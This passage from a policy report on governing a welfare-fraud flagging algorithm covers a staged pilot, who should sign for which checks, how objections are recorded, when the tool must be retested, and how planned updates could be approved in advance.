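Suppose version 4 would flag 925 people a year in group A and 325 in group B and still find 300 errors. The city tests it on 4,000 fresh applications, and the other four results stay the same. The gap is now 3.5 points, but the 95% interval runs from about one to six points, so the verdict on fairness is unknown.

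Mukundan and colleagues suggest that when the evidence supports only a range of values, an organisation should ask whether its action would be justified at every value in that range. Permanent adoption would not be justified, because the gap could be as large as six points, which is over the five-point limit. A pilot would be easier to justify, because even a six-point gap is smaller than the caseworkers' gap. If the observed gap stayed at 3.5 points, the city would need about 12,000 applications in total to bring the upper end of the interval below five.

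The council could therefore approve a pilot of version 4 on these conditions:

- **Permitted use.** Caseworkers use the flag only to choose which new applications to investigate. They read each flagged file first and write down their reason for investigating.
- **Payments.** Nobody delays a payment because of a flag.
- **First stage.** For three months, the tool scores a random quarter of applications. About 625 applications and 78 flags are too few to measure fairness, but enough to see whether staff follow the instructions.
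- **Second stage.** For up to 18 months, it scores a random half, or about 7,500 applications. Together with the earlier test and the first stage, this gives just over the 12,000 needed.
- **Stopping.** The pilot ends early if someone freezes a payment because of a flag, or if the whole interval for the gap is above five points at one of two review dates set in advance.
- **Expiry.** The permission lapses after 21 months unless the council votes to renew it.

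Twenty-one months is a long time for a pilot. If the benefit rules change halfway through, the city may have to start counting again.

### Signatures and dissent

Each party should sign for what they can check. The supplier signs for the model's version and training data, the auditor for the test results, and the head of the welfare department for the procedures that staff follow. The council signs for the decision to deploy, because it requires judging which harms to accept. In a letter to its audit office, Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) similarly says that high-risk algorithms will go to the city's executive board for approval.

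Amsterdam's experience also shows why dissent should reach the people who decide. The city rejected the Participation Council's main demand, but the council's objections led the developers to remove age and other variables, which improved the tool. City council members, however, learned of the project only in March 2023, a year after those objections and just before the pilot.

The invented city could attach every objection to the decision in the objector's own words, with a written reply. Where possible, the reply should turn the objection into a test. For example, De Zwart's warning about migrant women could be tested by comparing that subgroup's false-positive rate with those of other groups, or by reading every file if the subgroup is too small. The council has to answer objections that cannot be tested, such as the view that nobody should profile welfare applicants at all, with reasons.

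### Changes that end the assurance

Dstl advises retesting after every change to the data, algorithm or hardware. The welfare tool should also be retested after changes in the law or in what staff do.

| Change | What the city must do before relying on the tool again |
|---|---|
| New model version | Repeat the accuracy, reliability, fairness and value tests on fresh files |
| New cut-off | Recalculate all the rates, and obtain the council's approval |
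| New instructions to caseworkers | Repeat the trial of how staff respond to correct and incorrect flags |
| New benefit rules | Check legality again, and draw a new random sample |
| New population, such as existing claimants | Repeat every check, starting with the legal basis |
| New purpose, such as predicting fraud | Treat it as a new system with a new label |
| No known change for a year | Test a random sample for drift |

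The contract should require the supplier to announce every update and let the city refuse it. Otherwise, a supplier that runs the model on its own servers could replace the tested version overnight.

### Approving planned changes in advance

Having to repeat every test for each small update could discourage a supplier from fixing known faults. US medical device law offers a partial solution. Since December 2022, it has expressly allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device.

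In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, including the results that count as passing, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can then release an update without applying to the FDA again if the update follows the plan and passes the tests. The update must keep the device within its intended use, and a change outside the plan may need a new application. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, a system that continues to learn after release does not need a new conformity assessment for changes that the supplier specified in the original one.

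The city could approve a plan for yearly retraining in advance if the supplier used the same input fields and the tool still produced 1,250 flags a year. The plan would not cover new fields, since each needs its own legal basis. It should compare every update with the version the council first approved. If it instead allowed each update to lose one percentage point of sensitivity from the previous version, ten updates could lower the tool's sensitivity from 60% to 50%, the same as the caseworkers', without any update failing.

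Approving updates in advance removes the need for a vote on each one, but staff would still have to examine about 4,000 fresh applications per update, nearly all of them sound. The council therefore has a reason to limit how many updates the plan allows.
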